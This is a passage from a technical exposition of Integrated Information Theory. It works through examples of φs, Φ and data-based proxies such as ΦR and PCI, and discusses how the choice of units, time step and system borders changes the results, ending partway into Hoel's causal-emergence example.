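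As an example, take the copying pair in state 10 but make the copying imperfect. A takes B's value 90% of the time, and B takes A's value 80% of the time. The most likely next state is 01, with probability 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. Its average probability over all starting states is 0.25, so its intrinsic information is 0.72 × log₂(0.72 ÷ 0.25) = 1.10 ibits. No other next state has a positive value, so 01 is the specified effect. It is also the specified cause, with the same numbers. There are three cuts:

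| Connections noised | Probability of 01 after the cut | Integrated information (ibits) | Connections cut | Value per connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 | 0.49 | 1 | 0.49 |
| B to A | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| Both | 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 | 1.10 | 2 | 0.55 |

The connection from A to B is the weakest link, and φs is 0.49 ibits. If C also copied B but sent nothing back, the three units together would have a φs of zero, because C would have no outputs for noise to disrupt.

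As in 2003, choosing the cut by one number and reporting another can make the result jump. If both copies are 90% reliable, the three cuts tie at 0.69 per connection. Albantakis and colleagues break such ties by choosing the cut with the largest value before division by the number of connections, so φs is 1.37 ibits. If the reliability of one copy drops to 89%, the tie disappears and φs falls to 0.67.

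Marshall and colleagues tested the search on networks of four noisy units, all off. When the connections formed a symmetrical ring, φs was 0.34 ibits, 48% of the intrinsic information. When three units were strongly connected to one another and weakly connected to the fourth, the minimum partition separated the fourth unit and φs was 0.06, or 10%. When the network consisted of two strongly connected pairs with weak links between them, the minimum partition separated the pairs and φs was 0.15, or 21%.

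### Minimal and maximal existence

The calculation takes a minimum at some points and a maximum at others, which Albantakis and colleagues justify by two principles. One, the *principle of minimal existence*, is that "nothing exists more than the least it exists". A system must have both a cause and an effect, so it exists only as much as the weaker of the two. It must also hold together across every cut, so it exists as one thing only as much as it holds together at its weakest point.

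The *principle of maximal existence* is that "what exists is what exists the most". It applies when there are several candidates for one role. The effect of a state is the possible effect with the most intrinsic information, and the complex is the set of units with the highest φs among overlapping sets. Albantakis and colleagues also use this principle to settle ties, including the one between the three cuts above.

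A set of units is a complex if its φs is higher than that of every other set that shares a unit with it. To find complexes, one calculates φs for every subset, takes the subset with the highest value, sets its units aside, and searches the remainder in the same way. The units set aside still count as background. In Albantakis and colleagues' three-unit example, A and B together have a φs of 0.17, all three units have 0.13, and A alone has 0.04. A and B therefore form the complex, and C is excluded even though adding it still gives a positive value.

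The system with the highest φs can be a single unit. Marshall and colleagues analysed a network with a ring of five moderately noisy units, a very noisy pair, and a single unit connected mainly to itself. All three were complexes, but the single unit had the highest φs, at 0.49 ibits, compared with 0.12 for the ring and 0.06 for the pair. Under IIT 3.0, a single unit could never be a complex because it can't be divided, but IIT 4.0 treats all of its intrinsic information as integrated.

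The two principles are premises about existence, which Albantakis and colleagues offer as good explanations. The mathematics works equally well with a different rule for selecting complexes, such as one that allows them to overlap. Critics have questioned, in particular, the use of a maximum to select them.

### φs and the larger Φ

In 2003 and 2008, a single number both identified the complex and measured how much consciousness it had. IIT 4.0 uses φs to identify the complex and Φ, or *structure integrated information*, as the quantity of consciousness that the theory assigns to it.

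To calculate Φ, one examines every subset of the complex's units. A subset forms a *distinction*, the successor to the "concept" of IIT 3.0, if it specifies an irreducible cause and an irreducible effect within the complex, and these agree with the cause and effect of the complex as a whole. *Relations* join distinctions whose causes or effects include the same units in the same states. Each distinction and relation has its own value, and Φ is the sum of these values and does not involve cutting the system.

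For the perfect copying pair in state 10, φs is 2 ibits, with the same tie between cuts as before. A, which is on, specifies that B was on and will be on, and this distinction contributes 1 ibit to Φ. B, which is off, specifies that A was off and will be off, which contributes another ibit. A and B together specify nothing more than they do separately. Each distinction's cause also overlaps its own effect, since both concern the same unit in the same state, and Albantakis and colleagues count this as a relation that contributes 1 ibit. The two distinctions and two relations therefore give a Φ of 4 ibits.

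In larger systems φs and Φ can differ greatly, because the number of possible relations grows much faster than the number of units. Five units can have up to 31 distinctions and more than two billion relations. A small difference in φs can therefore exclude a set of units whose Φ would have been much larger.

### 2026: the need for alternatives

Under the 2023 formula, the single unit that scores highest is one that copies its own state without error. If it is on, it was certainly on before and will certainly be on next. An experimenter can switch it off and see that it stays off, and so knows that it has two possible states. In *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power*, Mayner, Marshall and Tononi argue that the unit has only one possible state when left to itself. They reason that a system with no alternatives can't make a difference to itself, so it should not count as existing for itself.

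They therefore added a second requirement. *Intrinsic differentiation* measures how far a system leaves alternatives open. It is the intrinsic difference between a distribution that makes the specified state certain and the system's actual distribution, which works out as

−log₂ p

where p is the probability of the specified state. It is zero if that state is certain and grows as the state becomes less likely. They renamed the 2023 quantity *intrinsic specification*, and intrinsic information is now the smaller of the two, taken over both cause and effect. Finally, φs is the smallest of φc, φe and this new intrinsic information. The search for the specified states and the minimum partition stays the same.

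Consider a single unit that keeps its present state with probability p and switches with probability 1 − p, where p is at least 0.5. Without any influence of its state, it would be on half the time, so its intrinsic specification is p log₂(p ÷ 0.5), or p log₂ 2p. The cause and effect sides are identical, and there is nothing to cut. Its integrated information is

φs = min( p log₂ 2p, −log₂ p )

| p | Specification, p log₂ 2p | Differentiation, −log₂ p | φs in 2026 |
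|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.16 |
| 0.744 | 0.427 | 0.427 | 0.427 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The second column also gives the 2023 value of φs, which rises to 1 ibit for the perfect copier. The 2026 value peaks at 0.427 ibits where the two curves cross, at p ≈ 0.744, and falls to zero for the perfect copier.

The revision reverses some earlier comparisons. The pair that copied with reliabilities of 90% and 80% had a φs of 0.49 ibits. This barely changes, to 0.47, because its specified state has a probability of 0.72 and −log₂ 0.72 is 0.47. For the pair with two 90% copies, φs drops from 1.37 to 0.30, so the noisier pair now has the higher value. The perfect copying pair goes from 2 ibits to 0. φs is also 0 for every other system whose next state is certain, including the three AND gates and the OR, AND and XOR gates of IIT 3.0.

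Larger systems can score higher, but the cap slows the growth. *Intrinsic Cause–Effect Power* considers n binary units whose present state repeats with probability p, with the remaining probability spread evenly over the other states. As n grows, the value of p that maximizes intrinsic information falls, and the maximum rises. With ten units, the maximum occurs at p = 1/4, where −log₂(1/4) and 1/4 × log₂(1024 ÷ 4) both equal 2. The maximum is therefore 2 ibits, whereas ten noiseless units could have 10 ibits of intrinsic information under the 2023 formula.

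A φs of 10 ibits requires a specified state with a probability p of at most 1/1024. Intrinsic specification can't exceed p times the number of binary units, so the system would need at least 10,240 units. Values from before and after the revision are therefore not comparable, even though both are in ibits.

The revision need not change which units form a complex. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi reanalysed a six-unit network from an earlier paper, varying a parameter K, with higher values making the units more reliable. All six units formed one complex when K was above about 0.775 and split into pairs below that. The new cap lowered φs only when K was above about 2.84. The original analysis used K = 4, so the revision lowers the network's φs, but the six units still form one complex.

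Their case for the change is conceptual, and one can question how far it goes. Intrinsic differentiation, one half of the measure, leaves out the states that only an experimenter could bring about. Intrinsic specification, the other half, still relies on them, because it compares p with an average over every state one could set the system to.

The cap also makes the source of a system's randomness matter. Mayner, Marshall and Tononi distinguish intrinsic differentiation from randomness in the underlying physics, because a unit made of many smaller units can be unpredictable at its own scale even when the smaller units are nearly deterministic. Whether the larger unit scores higher than the smaller ones now depends partly on how noisy the smaller ones are.

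## Measures that can be computed from recorded data

Calculating φs requires the system's complete TPM, which an experimenter can fill in only by setting the system to each of its states, and nobody can do this to a brain. A recording of 100 on-or-off channels has about 10^30 possible states, and an hour of recording at a thousand samples a second captures at most 3.6 million of them. Many signals, such as voltages, also vary continuously, and no probability distribution makes all values on an unbounded scale equally likely. The 2008 measure applies only to systems that have discrete states and whose next state depends only on the present one. Barrett and Seth (2011), in *Practical Measures of Integrated Information for Time-Series Data*, concluded that researchers could rarely use this measure in practice.

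One proposal is to use the states that a system visits by itself. From a long recording, one can estimate how often each pair of past and present states occurs, and calculate the information quantities from those frequencies. As Mediano, Seth and Barrett note in *Measuring Integrated Information*, the result then describes which states tended to precede the present one, not which states could have caused it. The method also assumes that the system's statistics stay constant. That is doubtful over a long recording, but a short one may miss states that the system would have reached later.

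### The whole minus its parts

Barrett and Seth's measure asks how much better one can predict a system's present from its past by using the whole system than by using each part separately. For a cut into parts A and B,

Φ = I(whole's past; whole's present) − I(A's past; A's present) − I(B's past; B's present)

where "past" means a fixed time earlier. In larger systems, one evaluates this for every cut and reports the value at the minimum partition.

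If an experimenter sets the copying pair to each of its four states equally often, the pair's past gives 2 bits of information about its present, and neither unit's past gives any information about that unit's own present. So Φ is 2 bits, which matches the 2008 value.

If the pair starts in state 10 and is left alone, it alternates between 10 and 01. The whole visits only two states, so its past gives 1 bit about its present. A and B each alternate too, so the past of each gives 1 bit about its own present. Φ is therefore 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 bit.

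The negative value comes from counting the same bit twice. A and B are always opposite, so either one predicts everything the other does. The formula subtracts this shared, or redundant, information once for each part. Two unconnected units that each flip their own value would produce the same recording and also score −1, although a measure of integration should give them 0. Mediano, Seth and Barrett suggest treating Φ as the balance between synergy (information available only from the parts together) and redundancy. On that reading, a positive value shows that the whole predicts better than the parts, but a negative value doesn't show the opposite.

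### Measures that stay at zero or above

*Stochastic interaction*, which Barrett and Seth also adapted to recordings, uses uncertainty instead of information. It measures how much uncertainty about the past increases when one looks at each part's present separately. It is never negative, but it counts any correlation between the parts at the same moment as integration.

Masafumi Oizumi, first author on the IIT 3.0 paper, and four colleagues defined Φ* ("phi star") in *Measuring Integrated Information from the Decoding Perspective* (2016). The measure is based on a decoder that infers a system's past from its present. With an accurate model of the system, the decoder recovers all the information that the present holds about the past. With a false model in which each part evolves independently, it recovers less, and Φ* is the difference.

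The geometric measure, ΦG, also relies on a disconnected model of the system. *A unified framework for information integration based on information geometry* (Oizumi, Tsuchiya and Amari, 2015) defines ΦG as the divergence of the system's actual probability distribution from the closest distribution it could have if its parts didn't influence each other over time. The parts may still be correlated at the same moment in this model, so a shared outside input doesn't raise the value.

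The revised measure, ΦR, adds the redundancy back once to the original formula. In *Integrated information as a common signature of dynamical and information-processing complexity*, Mediano and colleagues estimate the redundancy as the smallest amount of information that either part's past gives about either part's present. For the alternating pair, all four of these amounts are 1 bit, so ΦR is −1 + 1 = 0.

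The table gives all five measures for three recordings. In the third recording, a new coin toss at each step turns both units on or both off, like two photodiodes in front of a flickering screen.

| Measure (bits) | Copying pair, all four states equally often | Copying pair left alternating | Two units following one coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole minus parts, Φ | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| Stochastic interaction | 2 | 0 | 1 |
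| Φ* | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| ΦG | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ΦR | 2 | 0 | 0 |

In the first column, ΦG is lower because its disconnected model can make its predictions for A and B both right or both wrong. That model predicts the next state correctly half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for independent guesses. In the second column, 0 is the most reasonable value because the recording can't show that the units are connected.

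One weakness of ΦR is that information theorists haven't agreed on how to measure redundancy. Taking the smallest amount of information that any part carries is simple, but it doesn't check that the parts carry the same information. ΦR is also sensitive to errors in the recording. Mediano and colleagues simulated eight groups of 32 oscillators and recorded which groups were in step. Flipping 5% of the entries in that record reduced ΦR by up to 70%.

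### How many definitions there are, and how far they agree

These measures are a small selection of those possible. *Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (Tegmark, 2016) classifies the possibilities by three choices: how to construct the disconnected version of the system (5 options), which probability distributions to compare (12), and how to score the difference between them (7). Only a handful of the 420 combinations meet a few basic requirements, such as never being negative, and some of those are identical. The classification does not include ΦG.

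Mediano, Seth and Barrett tested six measures on simulated networks whose units had graded activity and Gaussian noise, like those in Tononi and Sporns's simulations. Four of the measures were whole-minus-parts Φ, stochastic interaction, Φ* and ΦG. The other two were causal density, computed here as the average flow of information between pairs of units, and *integrated synergy*, the information about the future that no part can supply by itself. The study did not include ΦR.

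In the first test system, each of two units receives 0.4 times its own previous value and 0.4 times the other's. When the noise in the two units is independent, the system's past gives 0.74 bits of information about its present, and Φ is 0.12 bits. When the noise has a correlation of 0.9, the system's past still gives 0.74 bits, but Φ falls to −0.65 bits. A good measure should approach zero as the correlation approaches 1, because the units are then almost copies of each other. Φ*, integrated synergy and causal density do this, but ΦG doesn't change and stochastic interaction grows without limit.

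The comparison then covered six networks of eight units with the same overall coupling strength: a one-way ring, a two-way ring, a fully connected network, a "small-world" ring with two long-range shortcuts, and two networks that earlier researchers had optimised for high Φ. The fully connected network ranked last on all six measures. The one-way ring ranked first on four measures and second on the other two.

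This agreement is only limited reassurance, because ΦG and integrated synergy ranked the networks in exactly the same order as the total information that the past gives about the present, which involves no cut. The rankings by these two measures and by Φ* also correlated negatively, at about −0.4, with a standard index of small-world structure, so networks with more complex wiring tended to score lower.

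No two measures agreed consistently across all the tests. Mediano, Seth and Barrett judged Φ erratic and considered Φ*, integrated synergy and causal density the most promising, because these three reflected both the independence of the units and their interaction. This is a judgement about which measures behave sensibly, but the tests could not show which was closest to the theory's own quantity, because nobody calculated that quantity for these networks.

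### Searching for the weakest cut

The search for the minimum partition is a separate obstacle for nearly all of these measures. Toker and Sommer (2019), in *Information integration in large brain networks*, report that eight units can be divided into parts in 4,140 ways and twelve units in more than 4.2 million. Allowing only two parts leaves fewer partitions to check, but 20 units still have 524,287 and 30 have more than 536 million, so a hundred electrodes have too many to search exhaustively.

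Mediano, Seth and Barrett considered only cuts into equal halves, which leaves 35 cuts to check for eight units. Another shortcut is to skip the search and cut every unit from every other. The 2023 study *Neuronal connected burst cascades bridge macroscale adaptive signatures across arousal states* did this with Φ* for 100 groups of recorded signals. The result is an upper bound on the value at the weakest cut and can be far above it.

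Toker and Sommer reasoned that the weakest cut probably follows the boundaries between groups of units whose activity is strongly correlated. They generated candidate cuts with *spectral clustering*, a standard method that finds such groups quickly. They then calculated ΦG for each cut, with a correction for size, and kept the cut with the lowest value.

In simulated networks of 14 and 16 units, which are small enough to search completely, this method found the exact minimum in 95 of 100 cases. The Queyranne algorithm, a general method that earlier researchers had successfully used to minimise integrated information without the size correction, found it in 3 cases. For networks of 50 to 300 units, Toker and Sommer cut each network in half so that they knew the correct cut. The ΦG of the cut they found was within 0.001 bits of the true value on average, though in the largest networks the cut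 was often not the correct one.

The method had more difficulty with recordings from real brains. In recordings from the surface of two macaques' brains, divided into sets of 14 electrodes, it found the exact minimum in 46 of 112 sets for one animal and 67 of 112 for the other. However, the average error in size-corrected ΦG was only 0.0001 to 0.0002 bits. When applied to the whole left cortex, the method separated the sensory areas at the back from the association areas at the front.

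### Integrated information under anaesthesia

The largest recent application of ΦR avoids the search by calculating ΦR for every pair of brain regions and taking the average. In *Convergent transcriptomic and connectomic controllers of information integration and its anaesthetic breakdown*, Luppi, Uhrig and colleagues (2026) calculated this average for each of a set of functional MRI scans, which track brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. The scans came from 15 humans, five macaques, four marmosets and 43 mice, either awake or under one of several anaesthetics.

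Average ΦR was lower under anaesthesia in all four species and with every drug except one light drug combination in mice. It rose again when the human volunteers recovered. To check that they were not just detecting a drug in the bloodstream, Luppi and colleagues also analysed macaques that stayed under propofol while electrodes stimulated the central thalamus, deep in the brain. This woke the animals and raised ΦR. Strong stimulation of a nearby control site did neither, but weak stimulation of that site raised ΦR slightly without waking the animals.

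The corrected measure, ΦR, tracked anaesthesia much better than the original whole-minus-parts Φ, which did not change in anaesthetised humans or macaques, rose in mice and marmosets, and was negative in several datasets. Luppi and colleagues used four measures together to predict how awake each macaque appeared, on a scale from 0 to 11. The model explained 57% of the variation, and ΦR accounted for about half of that. But the stimulation experiment involved only two anaesthetised animals, and an animal can be unresponsive without being unconscious.

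Luppi and colleagues say their average is probably a lower bound on the brain's integrated information, because it leaves out interactions among three or more regions. To include some of these, they repeated the analysis on 2,000 random sets of six regions, each split into two groups of three, and found a clearer drop, this time in both groups of anaesthetised mice. But an average over pairs can't be a lower bound on the value at the weakest cut. If the two hemispheres were completely disconnected, the value at the weakest cut would be zero, while pairs within each hemisphere would keep the average above zero. The study is good evidence that interactions between regions weaken under anaesthesia. Luppi and colleagues say they did not intend to test any version of IIT.

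### Perturbing the brain with a magnetic pulse

The *perturbational complexity index* (PCI) is closer to IIT in one respect, because it uses an intervention on the brain. A magnetic pulse from a coil beside the head activates a patch of cortex, and electrodes on the scalp record the response. PCI measures how varied that response is across electrodes and over time, roughly by how little one can compress the recording. A response that stays near the stimulated patch scores low, and so does one that looks the same at every electrode.

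PCI has the best record of any measure inspired by IIT. Barrett and colleagues report that it is reliably lower in deep sleep and under anaesthesia than in wakeful rest, and that clinicians use it to assess brain-injured patients who may be conscious but unable to respond. Tegmark notes that in the 2013 study that introduced PCI, it correctly distinguished conscious from unconscious people in a sample that included people who were awake, dreaming, sedated, in deep sleep, or "locked in" (awake but almost completely paralysed).

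These results support the idea that consciousness in humans goes with brain activity that is widespread and varied. Barrett and colleagues point out that the results fit weaker versions of IIT equally well, and arguably rival theories such as the global neuronal workspace, in which consciousness depends on broadcasting information widely across the brain. PCI involves no cut, no choice of units and no search for a complex, so its success can't confirm what IIT says about any of these. A pulse also puts the brain into only one unusual state, whereas the theory's calculation requires all possible states.

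### Proxies and approximations

Researchers often describe such measures as approximations of Φ. *Neuronal connected burst cascades* calls Φ* "an approximated measure", and the 2015 brain-imaging study *Stimulus Set Meaningfulness and Neurophysiological Differentiation* "estimated integrated information" with Φ* from two sets of 80 points in the brain. In the Φ* paper, Oizumi and colleagues called it a practical measure that "satisfies the theoretical requirements". One of these requirements is that the information from the separate parts must not exceed that of the whole. Barrett and colleagues cite a 2022 article by Tononi and others as an example of the claim that approximations of Φ can be applied to experimental data.

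Barrett and colleagues argue that every measure applied to brain data so far is a *proxy* for Φ, not an approximation of it. In their view, A approximates B only if both are well defined and there is a known limit on how far apart they can be. Newton's theory of gravity approximates Einstein's when one calculates a rocket's path, because physicists can work out the maximum error. Gross domestic product is only a proxy for a country's standard of living, because it is informative but no formula connects the two. The brain measures are proxies, they argue, because Φ is not well defined for a brain, and the usual measures reflect at most two of IIT's six axioms, information and integration.

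Their argument depends on that claim about brains, but small systems, where both quantities can be calculated, support the same conclusion. Suppose A is a fresh coin toss at every step and B copies A. All five measures in the table above give 1 bit, while φs is zero because B has no effect on A. For the pair of units that copy each other, set to all its states equally often, four of the five measures give 2 bits. The 2023 version of φs also gives 2 bits in every state, but the 2026 version gives zero.

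A proxy can still be useful, and researchers can test it on models. Barrett and colleagues mention a 2019 study that related PCI to an earlier version of Φ in small networks of logic gates. Toker and Sommer's clustering method is much closer to a strict approximation, because they could compare its results with a complete search and measure the error. But it approximates ΦG, and there is no known limit on how far ΦG can be from φs.

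## Why the result depends on the chosen units, time step and states

Every calculation so far, whether of φs or of a proxy for it, started from units that somebody had already chosen. Balduzzi and Tononi made this assumption openly. Their elements are indivisible by definition, and their time steps "could correspond to milliseconds for example". They left the question of a system's natural time frame to later work. This does no harm with logic gates, because whoever draws the network also decides what its parts are. A brain doesn't come with a list of parts, so someone has to answer four questions before computing anything:

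1. Which components count as single units? They need not all be the same size.
2. How long is one update?
3. Which states of a unit count as different? For a neuron, the choice might be between firing and not firing. For a group of neurons, it might be the number of spikes within some interval.
4. Which units lie inside the system, and which belong to its background?

The answers to the first three questions fix the *grain* of the description, and the answer to the fourth fixes the system's *border*.

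### Several descriptions of one pair

Over one update, the copying pair has a Φ of 2 bits by the 2003 measure. If the pair is observed only at every second step, A's value passes to B and back to A between observations, so each unit has the value it started with. Multiplying the pair's TPM by itself confirms this, since every state in the resulting table leads back to itself. Setting A by a coin toss now gives no information about B two steps later, so the cut loses no information and Φ is 0. Anyone who had only this second table would conclude that A and B were two unconnected memory cells. As the step gets longer, Φ keeps alternating between 2 bits for odd numbers of updates and 0 for even numbers.

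The result of zero depends on the experimenter setting A and B once and then leaving them alone. If B instead received a fresh coin toss in place of A's value at both updates, it would end up matching the second toss, and 1 bit would still pass from A to B. But that repeats the one-update experiment and doesn't measure A's effect on B over two updates.

The length of the update can also change the number of complexes. In the noisy pair from before, A copies B correctly 90% of the time and B copies A correctly 80% of the time. Over one update, the 2026 formula gives the pair a φs of 0.47 ibits and each unit alone 0, because neither affects itself directly, so the pair is one complex. Over two updates, A returns to its own value with probability 0.74, because both copies can be right (0.72) or both wrong (0.02), and the same is true of B. With the two-update table as the TPM, the pair has a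 φs of 0, while A and B have 0.42 ibits each, so each unit is a separate complex.

One can also treat the pair as a single element with the four states 00, 10, 01 and 11. This element has no parts, so it cannot be cut internally. The 2003 procedure starts with sets of two elements, so it gives a lone element no Φ. IIT 4.0 counts all of a single unit's intrinsic information as integrated, which causes a different problem. Two unconnected units that each keep their own state 90% of the time have a φs of 0 as a pair, but applying the 2026 formula to the same units described as a single four-state element gives 0.30 ibits.

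Marshall and colleagues rule out such elements by requiring every unit to have exactly two states. They argue that a unit with more states would need an internal mechanism to tell them apart, and that the unit could then contain any amount of causal power that no cut would reach. This requirement excludes the four-state element but leaves open what the two states should be. There are 14 ways to turn a pair of on-or-off units into a single on-or-off unit. For instance, the new unit could be on when both are on, when at least one is on, or when they match. If its state may depend on two successive updates of the pair, there are 65,534 ways. Half of these differ from the other half only in swapping the labels "on" and "off", which leaves 32,767.

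Grouping can create integration where there was none. Two separate copying pairs, A with B and C with D, have a Φ of 0 as a set of four, because separating the pairs loses no information. If A and C are grouped as one unit and B and D as another, that cut is no longer possible, because it would split both units. The only remaining cut severs every connection, so Φ is 4 bits even though the underlying system has not changed.

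A subtler redescription keeps two binary units but chooses different ones. The first is still A, and the second is "match", which is on when A and B have the same value. Together they still distinguish all four states of the pair. Swapping the values of A and B doesn't change whether they match, so "match" keeps its state. A keeps its value if "match" is on and flips if it is off. Influence between the units now runs only from "match" to A, and every version of φs gives 0 when influence runs one way. The 2023 formula gives 2 ibits for the original description.

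"Match" meets the definition of a unit, since an experimenter can set it and observe it. A natural objection is that A and B are things, while matching is only a fact about them. That seems right for two components on a workbench, but it relies on knowledge that isn't in the TPM. Excluding "match" therefore requires a further reason, such as where the components are or how they are built.

### Grain and borders

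In *System, Subsystem, Hive*, Fekete, van Leeuwen and Edelman (2016) called the problem of borders the boundary problem. (This Edelman is Shimon, a psychologist, not Tononi's collaborator Gerald.) A measure of consciousness that gives a high value for a waking brain will probably also give a positive value for a large part of that brain, for the brain plus some irrelevant attachment, and for a group of people. Fekete and colleagues named these the system/subsystem, embodiment and hive mind problems. Taken at face value, such a measure implies a huge number of overlapping minds.

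*Don’t forget the boundary problem!* (2023) points out that the philosopher Gregg Rosenberg raised a similar problem earlier. It also reports a database search that found 92 papers on consciousness and the "binding problem", the question of how separate features come together in one experience, but only five on the boundary problem.

In all three cases, the units are given and the question is which of them to include. Changing a system's border means adding or removing units, whereas changing its grain means dividing the same matter into different units. Settling one question does not settle the other. People who agreed that neurons were the right units could still disagree about whether the cerebellum's neurons belonged to the system, and people who agreed that the system was the cortex could still disagree about whether to count it in neurons or in groups of neurons.

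The choice of units limits where a border can go, though, because a border can run only between units. If A and C count as one unit, no border can separate the pair AB from the pair CD without splitting that unit. In the noisy copying pair, changing the length of the update replaced a single border around both units with a separate border around each.

IIT settles borders by counting only the set with the most integrated information among overlapping sets. Fekete and colleagues accepted that this rule is meant to solve the system/subsystem and hive mind problems, but doubted that it could settle the grain. The rule applies to one state of the system at a time, so the grain with the most integrated information could change from one moment to the next, whereas human experience seems to have a fairly steady grain. Two very different grains might also tie for the maximum. Changing the number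 of states per element, or the threshold between "on" and "off", might turn one complex into four equal ones.

Fekete and colleagues raised these as possibilities and did not calculate an example. They noted that such questions were hard to investigate because nobody could then compute the measure for more than about twelve binary elements. They wanted a demonstration that, for a given architecture, the same description gives the maximum in every state of activity. IIT does not require this, since it allows a complex to change as its state changes. But without something like it, the theory has no explanation for why experience is steady.

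### A maximum at some scale

As early as 2004, Tononi wrote that Φ would generally peak at some spatial and temporal "grain size", and that the search for complexes should take place at that scale. He guessed that the spatial scale for the cortex was the minicolumn, a narrow column of heavily interconnected neurons that share inputs and outputs. Neurons in a minicolumn that fire in synchrony may strongly affect the rest of the brain, while scattered firing by individual neurons may have little effect. Φ could therefore be higher for minicolumns than for neurons, even though there are fewer minicolumns. He expected Φ to be extremely low for elements the size of whole brain areas.

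He expected Φ to peak at a time step between tens and hundreds of milliseconds. If one stimulated half of the brain in many different ways and looked at the other half a tenth of a millisecond later, no signal would have arrived, and Φ would be zero. After about 100 milliseconds, the different stimuli would have had different effects. Waiting much longer would not help, because the network would gradually settle into states that no longer depended on the stimulus. This range seems to fit the timing of experience, since a fully formed percept takes about 100 to 200 milliseconds to develop.

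The argument about time is persuasive within its limits, since any network with conduction delays and fading responses will have some such peak. Tononi's guess about minicolumns is weaker, because it rests on an assumption about which firing patterns matter and he did no calculation to support it. Some systems have no best scale, such as the locked oscillators in Seth and colleagues' 2006 paper.

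Leung and Tsuchiya (2022), in *Emergence of Integrated Information at Macro Timescales in Real Neural Recordings*, looked for the time step at which Φ peaks in data from 13 fruit flies. They recorded voltages at 15 sites across each fly's brain and counted a site as "on" when its voltage was above its median. They then calculated the IIT 3.0 version of Φ for pairs of sites, lengthening the time step in two ways. In the first, they compared each state with the state a given number of milliseconds later, skipping what came between. In the second, they averaged the voltage over blocks of that length and compared successive blocks.

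Skipping and averaging both worked on a simulation of two signals that influenced each other with a delay of ten time steps, with Φ highest at ten steps. In the flies, as Leung and Tsuchiya lengthened the update, Φ tended to fall with skipping and rise with averaging. Neither method showed a peak at an intermediate update, whether the flies were awake or anaesthetised. The ratio of waking to anaesthetised Φ peaked at about 5 milliseconds with skipping, but was highest at the shortest update with averaging.

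Anyone who lengthens the update must also decide how to define a unit's state over the longer interval. In Leung and Tsuchiya's analysis of fly brains, two reasonable definitions gave opposite trends. The analysis can't reveal the true grain of a fly's brain, because they built their transition probability matrices from passive recordings and each voltage sums the activity of many neurons.

### Why convenience is not enough

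A neuroscientist who only wants to compare brain scans can choose units that suit the instruments and use the same ones for every scan. The resulting value of integrated information applies to the system as described in those units.

IIT claims more than this. Albantakis and colleagues hold that how much a system exists for itself can't be arbitrary or depend on an observer. If φs determines which sets of units are conscious, then whether a set is a complex can't depend on whether a researcher samples every millisecond or every two. Ordinary changes of measurement unit, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, are harmless because a formula converts one value into the other. But no formula converts the copying pair's 2 bits over one update into its 0 bits over two. The two-update table doesn't contain the information needed for a conversion, because two unconnected memory cells have exactly the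 same table.

Barrett and Mediano (2019), in *The Φ measure of integrated information is not well-defined*, also conclude from IIT's own premises that if Φ is a fundamental quantity, the choice of grain in space, time and states must not depend on the observer. They separate this requirement from the practical difficulty of finding the right grain. Nobody can search every possible description of a brain, but one of them could still be the best. The theory needs a rule that picks out one description, even if nobody can carry it out.

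One answer is that no rule determines the right units, time step and states, so the choice is a convention and every value of Φ should be reported with the description that produced it. A second is to use the finest level, with the smallest components and shortest updates that anyone can set and observe, so that nothing is left out. A third is to prefer the level that best predicts itself, meaning that its present state contains everything relevant to its next one. Only some descriptions of a system meet this condition. A fourth, from Tononi and his colleagues, is to use the level with the most causal power, whether or not it is the finest.

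## Whether a coarser description can have more causal power

Choosing the level with the most causal power makes sense only if a coarse level can have more of it than the finest one. This at first seems impossible, because the fine description determines the coarse one. If you know what every neuron in a group is doing, you know what the group is doing, but the reverse isn't true. The neurons can therefore appear to do all the causing, with the group as a convenient summary.

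Erik Hoel, then a doctoral student with Tononi, challenged this conclusion in a 2013 paper with Albantakis and Tononi, which he reprinted as a chapter of his thesis, *Brain Organization and Information Integration* (Hoel 2016). They agreed that the fine description determines the coarse one, but claimed that the coarse level sometimes has more causal power when both levels are measured.

### The effective information of a whole system

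Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi measured the *effective information of a system*, which, unlike the 2003 measure, involves no cut. An experimenter sets the whole system to each of its n states equally often and records the probabilities of the next state. These probabilities form the rows of the TPM. The average of all the rows is the best prediction one could make without knowing which state the experimenter had chosen. Effective information is the average divergence of the rows from that average row:

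EI = (1/n) Σ D(row for state s ‖ average row)

Effective information is the mutual information between the state that the experimenter sets and the state that follows. The copying pair has 2 bits of effective information, the maximum for four states. Two unconnected units that each keep their own state also have 2 bits, so effective information does not measure integration.

Two things can reduce effective information. One is noise, which makes a state's effect unpredictable. The other is convergence, when several states have the same effect. *Determinism* measures the absence of noise, and *degeneracy* measures convergence:

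Determinism = 1 − (average entropy of the rows ÷ log₂ n)

Degeneracy = 1 − (entropy of the average row ÷ log₂ n)

EI = (determinism − degeneracy) × log₂ n

If two units ignore their inputs and follow coin tosses, their determinism is 0. If they always turn off, whatever state they were in, their determinism and degeneracy are both 1. Effective information is 0 in both cases. Hoel, Albantakis and Tononi call determinism minus degeneracy *effectiveness*. Grouping states always reduces log₂ n, so it can raise effective information only if effectiveness rises by a larger factor.

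### Four states, or two

*When the map is better than the territory* (Hoel, 2016) gives a small example of a system with four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, the system moves at random to any of those three states, including the one it is already in. From state 4, it stays in state 4.

| Present state | Next: 1 | Next: 2 | Next: 3 | Next: 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
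| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column adds up to 1, so the average row gives every state a probability of 1/4. In the first three rows, each possible next state is 4/3 times as likely as in the average row, so each of these rows diverges from the average by log₂(4/3), or 0.415 bits. The fourth row diverges by log₂ 4, or 2 bits. Effective information is the mean of the four divergences, (3 × 0.415 + 2) ÷ 4 = 0.81 bits. Determinism is 0.41 and degeneracy is 0.

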